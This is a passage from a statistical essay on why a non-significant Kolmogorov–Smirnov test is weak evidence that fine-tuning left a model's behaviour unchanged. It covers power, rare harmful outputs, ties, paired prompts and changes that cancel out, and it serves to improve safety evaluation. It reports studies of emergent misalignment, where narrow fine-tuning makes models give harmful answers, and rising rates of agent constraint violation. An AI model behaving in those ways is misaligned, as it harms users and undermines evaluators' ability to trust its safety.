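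Another problem with the KS test is that D is above zero even when the distributions are equal. For two samples of 1,000 scores from the same distribution, D averages about 0.039. The evaluator whose D was 0.04 therefore got almost exactly the average result for an unchanged model. Using 0.04 as the true KS distance in a power calculation would mean treating that noise as a real change.

Naming a change avoids this circularity, but choosing it after seeing the data leaves room for manipulation. Greenland (2012), in *Nonsignificance Plus High Power Does Not Imply Support for the Null*, describes a lawsuit over whether the drug gabapentin increases suicidality. The defence's statistician reported 80% power to detect a 3.18-fold increase in risk. The wanted power was fixed first, and the statistician worked backwards from it to find the size of the increase. The calculation also used a base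 rate from trials of many anti-epileptic drugs, which was more than four times higher than the rate among placebo patients in the gabapentin trials. For a doubling of risk, the power was under 25% with the statistician's base rate and under 10% with the rate from the gabapentin trials. The likelihood ratio of non-rejection is 0.21 for the 3.18-fold increase, but at least 0.94 for a doubling with the more relevant base rate. The gabapentin trials contained only three cases, so they provided very little evidence about the drug either way.

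Replication Index's *The Use of “Post-Hoc Power” Calculations* (2026) objects that critics have turned these warnings into suspicion of any power calculation made after the data are collected. The objection is fair, since the same formula with the same inputs gives the same answer before or after data collection. Calculating power beforehand matters because it stops the evaluator from choosing the inputs to suit the result.

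### When the size of the difference is known

So far we have assumed that the evaluator knows only whether the test rejected the null hypothesis. In practice they also know D and the p-value, which can change the conclusion.

Greenland describes a hypothetical trial in which 48 of 1,000 patients on a new treatment have an adverse event, compared with 32 of 1,000 on placebo. The p-value is 0.07, and the power to detect a doubling of risk is over 85%. If we know only that the result was non-significant, the likelihood ratio is below 0.16, which favours no effect over a doubling by more than six to one. But the observed relative risk is 1.5, which is proportionally closer to 2 than to 1, and the full data favour a doubling over no effect by 2.3 to one. The two ratios disagree because the first treats this result like any other non-significant result, most of which would have been much closer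 to no effect. Greenland concludes that power is useful only for planning studies, and that an analyst interested in a particular alternative should report the p-value for that alternative.

The philosopher Deborah Mayo replied to Greenland in a post on the blog Error Statistics with almost the same title, *Nonsignificance Plus High Power Does Not Imply Support for the Null* (2016). Mayo accepts the arithmetic but thinks it refutes only a misuse of power. In her view, when a test has high power to detect a doubling, a non-significant result supports the conclusion that the effect is smaller than a doubling, but not the stronger conclusion that there is no effect.

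Mayo prefers a measure called severity, which uses the observed result in place of the test's cut-off. For the claim that an effect is smaller than some value, severity is the probability of a larger difference than the one observed if the effect equalled that value. If this probability is high, the claim has passed a severe test. In Greenland's trial, the claim that the treatment less than doubles the risk has a severity of about 90%. This is compatible with his likelihood ratio, because the data favour a doubling over no effect but favour an intermediate effect over either.

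The same calculation works for the evaluator with 1,000 scores per model and a D of 0.04. Suppose the true KS distance were 0.08. At the score where the two cumulative curves are furthest apart, the gap between the samples would vary around 0.08 with a standard deviation of at most 0.022. The test would reject at least 81% of the time, and D would exceed 0.04 at least 96% of the time. The evaluator therefore has good evidence that the KS distance is below 0.08. If D had been 0.058, just below the critical value, the result would still be non-significant, but the 96% would fall to 84%.

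Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, wants safety research in general to adopt this standard. Navaie calls AI alignment an "evidence-of-absence problem" and argues that safety claims should have to survive severe tests, instead of summarising the tests a model happened to pass. Premise 2 of the evaluator's argument is this standard applied to a non-significant KS test.

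### Red-team tests that find nothing

Safety evaluators face the same problem when they try to provoke harmful outputs from a model, which is called red-teaming, and find none. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much such a result should change an evaluator's mind. A model with a true harm rate of 0.1% would answer 520 prompts without a harmful output 59% of the time, and a model with a rate of 0.05% would do so 77% of the time. The likelihood ratio of the higher rate to the lower is therefore 0.77, so an evaluator who began with even odds between the two rates would now give the higher one a probability of 44%.

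Kaur does not conclude that such tests are worthless. The same clean result is about 14 times as likely at a harm rate of 0.5% as at 1%. These figures assume that the prompts are independent, but many benchmarks contain groups of similar prompts. If the prompts come in groups of ten with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, 520 prompts give about as much information as 270 independent ones.

Comparing two models takes more data than putting a limit on one model's harm rate. Kaur estimates that AdvBench, with 520 prompts, has 22.6% power to detect a halving of the harm rate from 1%, and that HarmBench, with 400, has 18.7%. A non-significant result is therefore 0.81 times as likely on AdvBench, and 0.86 times as likely on HarmBench, if the rate has halved as if it hasn't changed, so it would barely count against a halving. Reaching 80% power would take about 3,700 prompts per model. These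 figures are for a direct comparison of harm rates, not for the KS test.

Kaur's general formula is the likelihood ratio of non-rejection with an attack's success rates in place of the test's rejection rates. If an attack succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, a single failure gives a ratio of 0.11. If it succeeds against 90% and 85%, the ratio is 0.67. Evaluators therefore need both rates, and Kaur recommends estimating the rate for unsafe models on a model known to have the dangerous capability. An evaluator using the KS test could similarly fine-tune a copy of the model to have the feared change and check how often the test detects it.

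How small the ratio needs to be depends on the stakes. By Kaur's reasoning, a regulator who starts from even odds and considers deploying an unsafe model 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay needs a ratio of 0.01 or less. A non-significant KS test at the 5% level gives a ratio that small only if its power to detect the dangerous change is at least 99%.

### Why another general-purpose test does not solve the problem

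A goodness-of-fit test, such as the KS test, checks whether data fit a given distribution. Janssen (2000) proved in *Global Power Functions of Goodness of Fit Tests* that no test of this kind is strong against all changes. So if the KS test is weak against some changes, an evaluator cannot replace it with a goodness-of-fit test that is strong against all of them.

The proof treats each possible change as a direction. On the rescaled score axis, where the reference distribution is uniform, a direction is a pattern of increases and decreases. One pattern might have more low scores and fewer high ones, and another might have more scores at both ends and fewer in the middle. Two patterns are orthogonal if multiplying them together point by point gives an average of zero, as it does for these two when each is symmetrical. Because a pattern can alternate between increase and decrease as often as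 we like, there are infinitely many mutually orthogonal ones. For any set of them, Janssen shows that

sum of (power − α)² ≤ α(1 − α)(e^(K²) − 1)

where K is the size of the changes relative to sampling noise. At K = 1.96, the best unbiased test designed for one particular pattern would detect it half the time at the 5% level. The right-hand side is then 2.17. Each pattern that a general test detects half the time uses up 0.45², or about 0.20, so there can be at most ten of them. Averaged over 1,000 orthogonal patterns, the test's power cannot exceed about 10%.

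The limit is looser for larger changes. If a specialised test could detect each pattern 80% of the time, the inequality would allow a general test to match it on as many as 216 of the infinitely many possible patterns.

Janssen reports that the KS test is most sensitive to shifts of the median. It can miss other patterns, as an example with 1,000 scores from each model shows. Suppose fine-tuning makes outputs up to 18% more common at one end of the scale and up to 18% less common at the other, with a smooth wave in between. A test designed for this pattern would detect it about 80% of the time. The KS distance is 0.056, close to the critical value of 0.061, so the KS test also has a fair chance of detecting it. Now suppose the wave alternates ten times across the scale, with peaks of the same height. A test designed for the new pattern would still detect it about 80% of the time. But each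 increase cancels the decrease before it, so the cumulative curves stay close together. The KS distance falls to 0.0056, and the KS test rejects barely more often than it would if nothing had changed.

Some statisticians have tried to get round the problem by letting the data choose which patterns to test. Inglot and Ledwina (1996), in *Asymptotic Optimality of Data-Driven Neyman’s Tests for Uniformity*, conclude that these tests, unlike the classical ones, adapt to a wide range of changes. Janssen replies that their result relies on a significance level that shrinks towards zero as the sample grows. If the level stays at 5% and the changes are small, the tests end up behaving like a test for a single pattern. Their power against every orthogonal pattern is then only 5%, and the KS test does better. Janssen (2003), in *Which power of goodness of fit tests can really be expected*, adds that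 no adaptive test is superior overall.

An evaluator can still improve on the KS test by choosing a test that is sensitive to the change they are worried about, but they first have to specify that change.

### What a useful non-significant result requires

The KS test is consistent and its bias shrinks as both samples grow, so with enough data a non-significant result can be good evidence against a change of a stated size.

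The psychologist Jacob Cohen described the procedure in a 1988 textbook, which the Error Statistics post quotes. The researcher sets a margin, then collects enough data to have high power to detect an effect of that size. If the result is not significant, the researcher may conclude that the effect is no larger than the margin. Mayo points out that a study with too little power for this can still support the weaker claim that the effect is smaller than whatever size the study had high power to detect.

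For the KS test, the margin can be a KS distance. The table gives the number of independent outputs needed from each model to guarantee a given power at the 5% level, wherever on the scale the largest gap lies. These numbers come from the large-sample approximation behind Massey's lower bound.

| True KS distance | Outputs per model for 80% power | Outputs per model for 95% power |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 630 | 950 |
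| 0.05 | 2,530 | 3,800 |
| 0.02 | 15,800 | 23,800 |
| 0.01 | 63,300 | 95,100 |

Ruling out a KS distance half as large takes four times as many outputs. With 1,000 outputs from each model, a non-significant result is strong evidence against a distance of 0.10 but almost no evidence against a distance of 0.01.

These are worst-case figures, so simulating the particular change of concern may show that fewer outputs are enough. Guarantees from more general theorems can be far too conservative to be useful. Maillard and Saumard prove such a guarantee for the version of the test that computes its p-value by repeatedly shuffling the scores between the two models. It doesn't rely on a large-sample approximation, but with 1,000 scores per model it ensures 80% power only when the KS distance is at least about 0.69.

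Hoenig and Heisey object even to Cohen's careful procedure, because it gives the wrong incentive. The larger the samples, the smaller the observed difference must be for the result to be non-significant. Suppose the evaluator has decided that a KS distance below 0.08 is harmless, and the true distance is 0.01. With 1,000 outputs per model, the test will usually not reject, and the evaluator can report no important change. With 100,000 outputs per model, the critical value is 0.006, and the test will reject at least about 96% of the time. The larger evaluation gives much better evidence that the change is harmless, but when the test rejects, Cohen's procedure doesn't let the evaluator say so. Equivalence tests avoid this problem because their null hypothesis is that there is an important difference.

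## Rare harmful outputs and coarse scores

Fine-tuning can leave nearly all of a model's outputs unchanged and make a few dangerous. The KS test is badly suited to detecting this because the KS distance can't exceed the fraction of outputs that changed, however harmful those outputs are.

Suppose fine-tuning replaces a random share ε of the outputs with harmful ones. Let F and G now stand for the cumulative curves of the two full score distributions, and let H be the curve for the harmful outputs alone. Then

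G(x) = (1 − ε) × F(x) + ε × H(x)

and the gap between the two models at any score is

F(x) − G(x) = ε × (F(x) − H(x))

F(x) and H(x) both lie between 0 and 1, so the gap is never larger than ε. It reaches ε if every harmful output scores above everything the reference model produces. Making the harmful outputs even worse then has no effect on the KS distance.

In the running example, each model has 1,000 outputs. Suppose 1% of the fine-tuned model's outputs are now very harmful and the reference model never produces such outputs. The fine-tuned sample will contain about ten of them. The KS distance is 0.01, which is below the critical value of 0.061.

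We can put a ceiling on the test's power by building the fine-tuned sample in two stages, a technique called coupling.

1. Draw 1,000 scores from the unchanged distribution. The KS test would reject equality between these and the reference scores about 5% of the time.
2. Replace each score with a harmful one with probability 1%. The result is a genuine sample from the fine-tuned model.
3. Each replacement moves the staircase by at most 0.001, so ten replacements change D by at most 0.010.

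The test can therefore reject only if D was already at least 0.051 before the replacements. The probability of this is about 15% by the large-sample formula for the p-value, and it barely changes if the number of replacements varies around ten.

The actual power is lower than this ceiling, which assumes that the replacements always widen the largest gap between the curves, whichever curve is higher. Harmful outputs only push the fine-tuned curve down. For replacements made at random, the large-sample approximation gives a power of about 6%. The likelihood ratio of non-rejection is then 0.99, so a non-significant result is almost no evidence against the change.

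The critical value falls to 0.01 only when there are about 37,000 outputs from each model. By the same approximation, the test then detects the change about 93% of the time. (The worst-case table in the previous section asks for more outputs, but here the largest gap is at the edge of the distribution, where chance variation is small.)

### Counting the harmful outputs

An evaluator worried about a few very harmful outputs can choose a harm threshold, count the outputs from each model that score above it, and use Fisher's exact test to compare the counts. The test takes the total number of harmful outputs as given and calculates how likely a split at least this uneven would be if the models were the same.

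If both models are equally likely to produce harmful outputs and there are six in total, the chance that all six come from the same model is about 2 × (1/2)⁶, or 3.1%. For five it is 6.2%, so at the 5% level a test comparing the counts rejects at six against none but not at five against none. In the running example, with 1,000 outputs per model, the fine-tuned model produces six or more harmful outputs about 93% of the time. Comparing the counts at that sample size is as likely to detect the change as the KS test is with 37,000 outputs per model.

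The difference in required sample size grows as the rate of harmful outputs, ε, falls. The count needs about ten harmful outputs on average, so it requires a sample size proportional to 1/ε. The KS critical value shrinks only in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size, so the KS test requires a sample size proportional to 1/ε².

| Share of outputs that become harmful | Outputs per model for the KS critical value to equal that share | Outputs per model for about ten harmful outputs |
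|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,500 | 200 |
| 1% | 37,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.4% | 230,000 | 2,500 |
| 0.1% | 3.7 million | 10,000 |

These figures assume that the reference model never crosses the threshold. If it sometimes does, the count needs more data.

The evaluator has to choose the threshold before seeing the scores, because trying many thresholds and reporting the most striking result will raise false alarms far more than 5% of the time. A count also misses any change that stays on one side of the threshold. If the threshold is 0.8 and fine-tuning raises every score from about 0.1 to about 0.5, the counts before and after are both zero, although D is close to 1.

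An evaluator worried about both kinds of change can run each test at the 2.5% level, which keeps the overall false-alarm rate at or below 5%. If one model produces no harmful outputs, the other then has to produce at least seven for the difference to be significant, which happens about 87% of the time in the running example.

### How rare the harm is in practice

Researchers have measured harm rates of this size in emergent misalignment, where training a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes it give harmful answers to unrelated questions.

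Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. They then asked eight standard questions, such as how to make money quickly, and sampled 100 answers to each. With up to 90% insecure code in the mixture, less than 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers and less than 2.1% of GPT-4.1's were misaligned. In another experiment, they trained GPT-4o on insecure code alone and then on 10,000 ordinary examples. Afterwards, 0.1% of its answers to the standard questions were misaligned, compared with none from the original model.

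Eight hundred answers per model are too few to detect such rates reliably, even by counting the misaligned answers directly. At a true rate of 0.4%, a model gives six or more misaligned answers out of 800 only about 10% of the time. The KS test's critical value at this sample size is 0.068, which is 17 times the largest KS distance that misaligned answers at that rate could cause.

Higher rates of misaligned answers can also leave the KS distance below the critical value. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, fine-tuned models on harmless data about aesthetic and scatological preferences. A judge model classed 54 of 918 coherent answers (5.9%) as misaligned after fine-tuning on the aesthetic data, and 47 of 1,039 (4.5%) after fine-tuning on the scatological data. If these answers were the only change, the KS distances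 would be at most 0.059 and 0.045. The critical values are 0.063 for two samples of 918 answers and 0.060 for two samples of 1,039.

Fine-tuning changes some models' behaviour far more than others'. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only two of 12 open models, and stopping training early avoided it in most cases. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and measured how much eight kinds of bad behaviour increased, as a fraction of the largest possible increase. The average increase was 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B and 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B. A KS test on 1,000 outputs would easily detect a change as large as Ministral's.

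Fine-tuning usually changes ordinary outputs too, so a KS test may reject the null hypothesis for reasons unrelated to rare harm. The evaluator would still have to look at the highest scores to see whether anything dangerous had appeared.

Researchers in this field already use a fixed threshold. Like the original study of emergent misalignment, Domingues and colleagues score answers from 0 (misaligned) to 100 (aligned) and count those below 30. Because the measured rate can depend on the threshold, they also check whether their ranking of the models holds with thresholds from 10 to 50.

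### Tests that give more weight to the extremes

Some tests are sensitive to rare extreme scores without requiring a threshold. *Detecting Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures in a Two-Sample Problem* (Huang, 2020) compares several of them with the KS test. In Huang's model, a share ε of one sample's scores is higher by μ, and the rest of the distribution is unchanged.

Huang lets the changed share ε shrink as the sample size n grows, with ε = n^(−β). The KS critical value shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/2), so if β is greater than 1/2, the changed share becomes negligible relative to it. Huang proves that the KS test is then powerless, meaning that in the limit its probabilities of a false alarm and of a missed change add up to at least 1, so an evaluator could do as well by ignoring the data. This is compatible with the test's consistency, which concerns a change whose size stays fixed as the samples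 grow.

A test called higher criticism succeeds in the same conditions, with both error probabilities approaching zero, provided that μ is large enough. For scores that follow a bell curve and β between 1/2 and 3/4, the boundary is

μ = √(2 × (β − 1/2) × log n)

in standard deviations. Below it, no test can work in the limit. A 1% share of 1,000 outputs corresponds to β = 2/3, which puts the boundary at about 1.5 standard deviations. At this sample size that is only a rough guide, because the theorem describes ever larger samples.

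Higher criticism divides the gap at each score by the amount of chance variation to expect there. If P(x) is the share of all the scores, from both models together, at or below x, the statistic is

HC = max over x of √(nm/(n+m)) × (F(x) − G(x)) / √(P(x) × (1 − P(x)))

where F and G are the sample curves again. In the running example, the gap of 0.01 just below the harmful scores is about 3.2 standard deviations. At the median, the same gap would be only 0.45 standard deviations. The KS test treats the two gaps alike.

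In effect, higher criticism performs the count at every possible threshold. This gives it many chances to find a large gap, so it needs a higher critical value than a count at one threshold chosen in advance. As a result, with 1,000 outputs per model, it detects the change in the running example less often than Fisher's test does. But the evaluator doesn't have to know where harmful scores begin. *Distribution-Free Tests for Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures* (2013) notes that, when the reference distribution is known, the test reaches the theoretical boundary without using the share of changed scores or the size of the shift as inputs.

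Huang also simulated the tests with 100,000 scores in each sample. When 10% of the scores had shifted, the KS test and higher criticism both came close to the best possible test, which requires knowing the distribution and the exact change. When 0.1% had shifted, the KS test was powerless, but higher criticism did only slightly worse than the best possible test. When only 0.01% had shifted, higher criticism did much worse than the best possible test, and also worse than a simpler method, the tail-run test.

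The tail-run test ranks all the scores from highest to lowest and counts how many come from the fine-tuned model before the first reference score. If nothing has changed, the probability of a run of five or more is about (1/2)⁵, or 3%. In the running example, the harmful outputs form a run of about ten, and the run reaches five about 97% of the time. The test is one-sided, so it can detect only an increase in harm. Its weakness is that one extreme reference score can end the run.

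The Anderson–Darling test also accounts for chance variation. It squares each gap, divides the square by P(x) × (1 − P(x)) and averages the results over the whole scale. This gives the extremes more weight than they have in the KS test, but the averaging dilutes a change that affects only a few outputs. In the running example, the change adds only about 0.2 to a statistic that averages 1 when nothing has changed and has a critical value of about 2.5. Arnold and Emerson (2011), in *Nonparametric Goodness-of-Fit Tests for Discrete Null Distributions*, recommend tests of this kind for distributions that differ a little everywhere, not for large differences in a small region.

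The Berk–Jones test takes the largest discrepancy, as higher criticism does, but measures each one with a likelihood ratio. This matters most when the expected count is tiny. Suppose a known reference model exceeds some score once in 100,000 outputs, and one of 1,000 fine-tuned outputs exceeds it. This would happen by chance about 1% of the time. Under higher criticism, the discrepancy is ten standard deviations, but the Berk–Jones likelihood ratio corresponds to about 2.7. Berk–Jones is therefore less likely to reject because of a single extreme output.

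Both tests lose some power against small shifts that affect many outputs. *Non-asymptotic detection of two-component mixtures with unknown means* (2013) compared higher criticism with a new test on samples of 100. The new test's advantage over higher criticism grew as the share of changed observations increased.

A compromise is to weight the extremes less heavily. Dimitrova, Jia and Kaishev (2026), in *Efficient exact calculation of p-values*, describe a family of tests that divide the gap by (P(x) × (1 − P(x)))^ν. Setting ν to 0 gives the KS test, and 1/2 gives higher criticism. They cite a finding that, for bell curves with different averages and spreads, power is greatest when ν is between 0.3 and 0.6.

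The Kuiper test adds the largest upward gap to the largest downward one and is about equally sensitive along the whole scale. It doesn't solve the problem of rare harmful outputs, because changing a share ε of the outputs can't produce a Kuiper distance greater than ε either. Its critical value for two samples of 1,000 is also higher than the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test's, at about 0.078.

### When many scores are equal

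Many outputs get the same score when a model grades harmfulness from 1 to 5, or when a classifier returns exactly 0 for almost everything. The usual KS p-value assumes that no two scores are equal, and is generally too large when many are tied.

Tied scores leave fewer places for a gap to appear between the two models' cumulative score distributions. If each model has 1,000 scores and none are tied, a gap can appear at any of 2,000 points. With five grades, it can appear only after grades 1, 2, 3 and 4. The largest of four gaps tends to be smaller than the largest of 2,000, but the standard p-value is calculated as if there were no ties. If the five grades are equally common, a nominal 5% test with 1,000 outputs per model raises a false alarm only about 1% of the time. It also detects fewer real changes than it would with a correct p-value.

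*Kolmogorov-Smirnov Tests*, the manual page for the test in the statistics software R, compares the samples 1, 2, 2, 3, 3 and 1, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 6. All of the first sample is at or below 3, compared with 4/7 of the second, so D = 3/7. Ignoring the ties gives a p-value of 0.545, but the correct value is 0.242. Arnold and Emerson compare three scores of 1 with a known reference that produces 1, 2 and 3 equally often. Allowing for the ties lowers the p-value from 0.139 to 0.074.

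The remedy is a permutation test, which works out what chance would produce from the observed scores themselves. *The power of visualizing distributional differences* (2024) sets out the procedure:

1. Compute D for the real samples.
2. Pool all the scores and randomly deal them into two groups of the original sizes.
3. Compute D for the two new groups.
4. Repeat the dealing and the calculation many times.
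5. Rank the real D among the simulated values. The p-value is the share of all these values, including the real one, that are at least as large as the real D.

Every random deal contains the same ties as the real data, so the comparison is fair.

Correcting for ties with a permutation test can greatly reduce the p-value when almost every score is zero. Suppose all 1,000 reference outputs score 0, as do 990 of the fine-tuned model's outputs, while the other ten are harmful and score 1. The KS statistic D is 0.010 and the standard p-value is 1.000. If the scores were randomly reassigned to the two groups, all ten 1s would land in the same group only about 0.2% of the time, so the permutation p-value is 0.002. With only two possible scores and equal sample sizes, the permutation KS test is the same as Fisher's exact test. If the other 1,990 outputs had finely varying scores, there would be few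 ties to correct, and the permutation test would fail to detect the ten harmful outputs, as the standard test does.

Software doesn't always make this correction automatically. The documentation for SciPy's standard two-sample function describes no adjustment for ties. R allows for ties by default only when the product of the two sample sizes is below 10,000, so with two samples of 1,000 the user has to request an exact or simulated p-value. Dimitrova and colleagues provide an R function that computes exact p-values with ties for much larger samples.

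A permutation test doesn't correct for other violated assumptions. *Detecting changes in maps of gamma spectra with Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests* (2015) used the KS test to look for changes in radiation readings grouped into energy bins. The binning created ties, which made the p-values too large. The permutation test fixed this, but it had a higher false-alarm rate than the standard test, and the excess grew with the size of the map cells.

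Evaluators can also avoid most ties when they collect the scores. Domingues and colleagues average all the scores the judge model could have given, weighted by the probability it assigned to each, instead of taking a single whole number. Two outputs therefore seldom receive exactly the same score.

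## From a score distribution to a model's behaviour

Even if the evaluator had unlimited outputs and found that the two score distributions were exactly equal, the model's behaviour could still have changed a great deal. Bias, low power and rare harms would not be the problem, because there would be no difference between the distributions for the test to miss.

An evaluation might use 1,000 prompts, of which 100 ask for help with making weapons, another 100 come from people who mention harming themselves, and the rest are ordinary. The reference model gives dangerous answers to the weapons prompts and careful answers to the self-harm prompts. After fine-tuning, the model answers the weapons prompts carefully and gives dangerous answers to the self-harm prompts.

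| Prompts | Number | Reference model's scores | Fine-tuned model's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | 100 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Self-harm | 100 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Everything else | 800 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Each model gives 100 answers that score 0.9 and 900 that score 0.1. The two cumulative curves are identical, so D is 0 and the p-value is 1. More outputs from the same mix of prompts would not change that. Yet fine-tuning has changed the answers to people who mention self-harm from never harmful to always harmful.

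The changes cancel because the overall curve is an average of the curves for the three groups:

F(x) = 0.1 × F_weapons(x) + 0.1 × F_self-harm(x) + 0.8 × F_other(x)

Swapping the first two curves leaves the sum unchanged only because both groups have the same weight. If 1% of real users' prompts concern weapons and 10% mention self-harm, the share of harmful answers in deployment rises from 1% to 10%.

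### Three meanings of "unchanged"

"Unchanged" can mean at least three things here:

- Equality overall: when we pool the outputs for all the prompts, each score is equally common in both models.
- Equality prompt by prompt: for every single prompt, the two models have the same distribution of scores.
- Equality of full outputs: for every single prompt, the two models produce each possible text with the same probability.

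If the original and fine-tuned models have the same distribution of full outputs for every prompt, they also have the same distribution of scores for every prompt, and therefore the same distribution of scores across all prompts combined. Neither implication holds in reverse. The KS test examines only the last of these three conditions, which is the weakest.

Taken literally, "behaviour unchanged" means that the full outputs are the same for every possible prompt. Few evaluators can mean that, since fine-tuning is meant to change some outputs. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, give another reason to use a weaker definition. A model might recommend radiation therapy in two different wordings, and a shift from one to the other wouldn't matter to anyone. They therefore compare outputs by similarity of meaning,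 and note that a non-significant result from their test does not imply that the models generate text in the same way.

In a safety report, the most sensible reading of "behaviour unchanged" is that each prompt's score distribution stays the same, for a score that captures the harm in question. Equal overall distributions would establish this in one situation, where fine-tuning can raise a prompt's harmfulness scores but never lower them. Each prompt's fine-tuned cumulative curve is then at or below its reference curve everywhere, so the averages of these curves across prompts can be equal only if the curves are equal for every prompt. An evaluator who relies on this has to explain why no prompt's answers could have become safer.

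### How often changes cancel

Cancellation is common in compression, another kind of model change. Developers compress models so that they run on cheaper hardware, usually by storing the weights with fewer bits, and often cite nearly equal benchmark accuracy as evidence that nothing important has changed. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) collected 1,707 paired comparisons, using public records of how a model and its compressed version did on each item of a benchmark. Singh measured churn, here the share of items that went from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

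Median churn was 12.0% and the median net change in accuracy was 2.2 percentage points, so churn was about five times as large. Within a typical comparison the ratio was lower, at 3.85, excluding comparisons with no net change. In 145 comparisons the two accuracies were identical, but in 128 of those the models got different questions right. In the most extreme of these, with 198 questions, 34 answers went from right to wrong and 34 from wrong to right.

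When each answer is scored right or wrong, the KS distance D is the difference between the two accuracies. D would therefore be 0 in all 145 of these comparisons, and the p-value would be 1.

These figures concern compression and accuracy. They come from community-made versions of models from around 2023 and one vendor's newer releases, which were not designed as a representative sample. Median churn was 13.7% in the older group and 4.8% in the newer one, but about 5.2 times the net change in both. Safety-relevant fine-tuning might produce more churn, because it is meant to alter some of a model's answers, while compression is meant to preserve them. It might also produce less, because if each model gives harmful answers to 1% of prompts, churn cannot exceed 2%. Even churn that low could mean that every harmful answer is now to a prompt the reference model handled safely.

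The evidence closer to safety is less complete. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) gives an example of a prompt whose answer went from safe to unsafe after ordinary fine-tuning, but one example doesn't show how often this happens. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) points out that even a new version that is clearly better overall can fail on items the old one got right. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026), which is about rewriting prompts to improve a model's results, reports churn alongside net accuracy for the same reason.

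An evaluator who measures churn in harmful answers needs a baseline, because a language model's output is usually partly random. If a model answers a prompt harmfully half the time, two runs of that model will differ half the time in whether they produce a harmful answer. More generally, if the probability of a harmful answer is q, the expected churn for that prompt is 2q(1 − q) even when the model hasn't changed. Running the reference model twice shows how much churn comes from randomness, and only churn beyond that is evidence of a change.

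### When both models answer the same prompts

Premise 3 of the evaluator's argument was that the data meet the test's assumptions, including that all the scores are independent. Evaluators often break this assumption by giving both models the same prompts. Sharing prompts is a good design because it removes differences in difficulty between two sets of prompts, but it makes the ordinary KS test the wrong analysis. A prompt that draws a harmful answer from one model often draws one from the other, so the two sets of scores resemble each other more than independent samples would, which tends to make D too small and the p-value too large.

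The error can be large. Suppose nothing has changed, and the two models get exactly the same score on 500 of the 1,000 prompts and unrelated scores on the rest. D is then half of what it would be for two independent samples of 500. It exceeds the critical value of 0.061 only if the D between those smaller samples exceeds 0.121, which happens about once in 800 comparisons. A nominal 5% test therefore has a false-alarm rate of about 0.1%.

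The ordinary test also misses real changes. If fine-tuning produced a KS distance of 0.05 in the middle of this distribution, the test would detect it roughly 25% of the time. With a critical value that allowed for the pairing, about 0.043, it would detect the change roughly 67% of the time. Ignoring the pairing therefore favours the evaluator's hoped-for conclusion of "no change".

A paired permutation test corrects this error. The evaluator tosses a coin for each prompt to decide whether to swap the two models' scores, then recomputes D. Repeating this many times shows which values of D chance produces. Pooling all the scores and reassigning them at random, as in the permutation test for ties, would break up the pairs and leave the error in place.

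For yes-or-no results, the equivalent is McNemar's test, which uses only the prompts where the models' results differ. Say the reference model answers 82 of 1,000 prompts harmfully and the fine-tuned model answers 100 harmfully. Fisher's exact test, which ignores the pairing, gives a p-value of about 0.19. If 30 prompts went from safe to harmful and 12 went from harmful to safe, McNemar's test gives 0.008.

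*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) tested the safety of older and newer models from nine product families on the same 40 scenarios and calculated paired confidence intervals. The measured rate of misalignment fell in five families and rose in four. It rose by 22.8 percentage points for Grok and 14.9 for GPT, and both intervals exclude zero.

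A paired analysis fixes the problem with premise 3 but still doesn't reveal changes that cancel out. In Singh's comparison with 34 answers changing in each direction, McNemar's test gives a p-value of 1, because it tests whether changes in one direction outnumber those in the other. In the example with weapons and self-harm, the paired permutation test would also be non-significant, since D is still 0.

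To test equality prompt by prompt, the evaluator needs several outputs from each model for every prompt. They can compute D for each prompt, add up the results, and compare the total with the totals they get after shuffling outputs between the models within each prompt. With five outputs per model, every weapons and self-harm prompt would have a D of 1, so this test would easily detect the change. Testing each group separately would also detect it, if the evaluator had named the groups in advance.

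### Repeated outputs and related prompts

Using several outputs per prompt creates its own problem for the ordinary KS test, because ten answers to one prompt carry less information than ten independent scores. The same is true of the groups of similar prompts in Kaur's calculation.

If the two models answered different prompts, correlation between answers to the same prompt makes false alarms too common. Suppose each model answered its own random set of 100 prompts ten times, and this correlation is 0.1 at every score level. The variance of the gap between the two empirical cumulative distributions is then 1 + 9 × 0.1, or 1.9, times what the test assumes, and the false-alarm rate at a nominal 5% is about 29%. If all ten answers to a prompt always got the same score, the 1,000 scores would carry only as much information as 100 independent ones, and the rate would be about 97%.

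If both models answered the same prompts, the effect on the test depends on the claim. When nothing has changed on any prompt, differences between prompts cancel out and the test still rejects too rarely. But when fine-tuning has changed individual prompts' outputs and the claim is about a wider population of prompts, the test can reject too often. For example, fine-tuning might switch half of all prompts from always harmful to always safe outputs and the other half from always safe to always harmful, leaving the overall distribution the same. An evaluator samples 100 prompts and collects 100 outputs per prompt from each model. Unless the sample contains exactly 50 prompts of each kind, the test statistic D is at least 0.02, just above the critical value of 0.019 for samples of 10,000. The test therefore rejects about 92% of the time, even though the overall distribution it is supposed to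 test has not changed.

The remedy is to treat the prompt, or the group of related prompts, as the unit of analysis. A cluster bootstrap does this for a confidence interval by repeatedly drawing whole prompts at random, with all their outputs, and recalculating the difference. Zhang and Yang (2026) use this method in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, where AI judges scored 348 research proposals, many of them several times.

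Scores that compare two outputs need similar care. Rauba and colleagues measure the similarity between pairs of outputs. Twenty outputs from each of two models give 190 similarities within the reference model's outputs and 400 between the two models. A KS test on these 590 numbers would treat them as independent, although they come from only 40 texts. Rauba and colleagues instead shuffle the texts and recompute every similarity.

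### What the score leaves out

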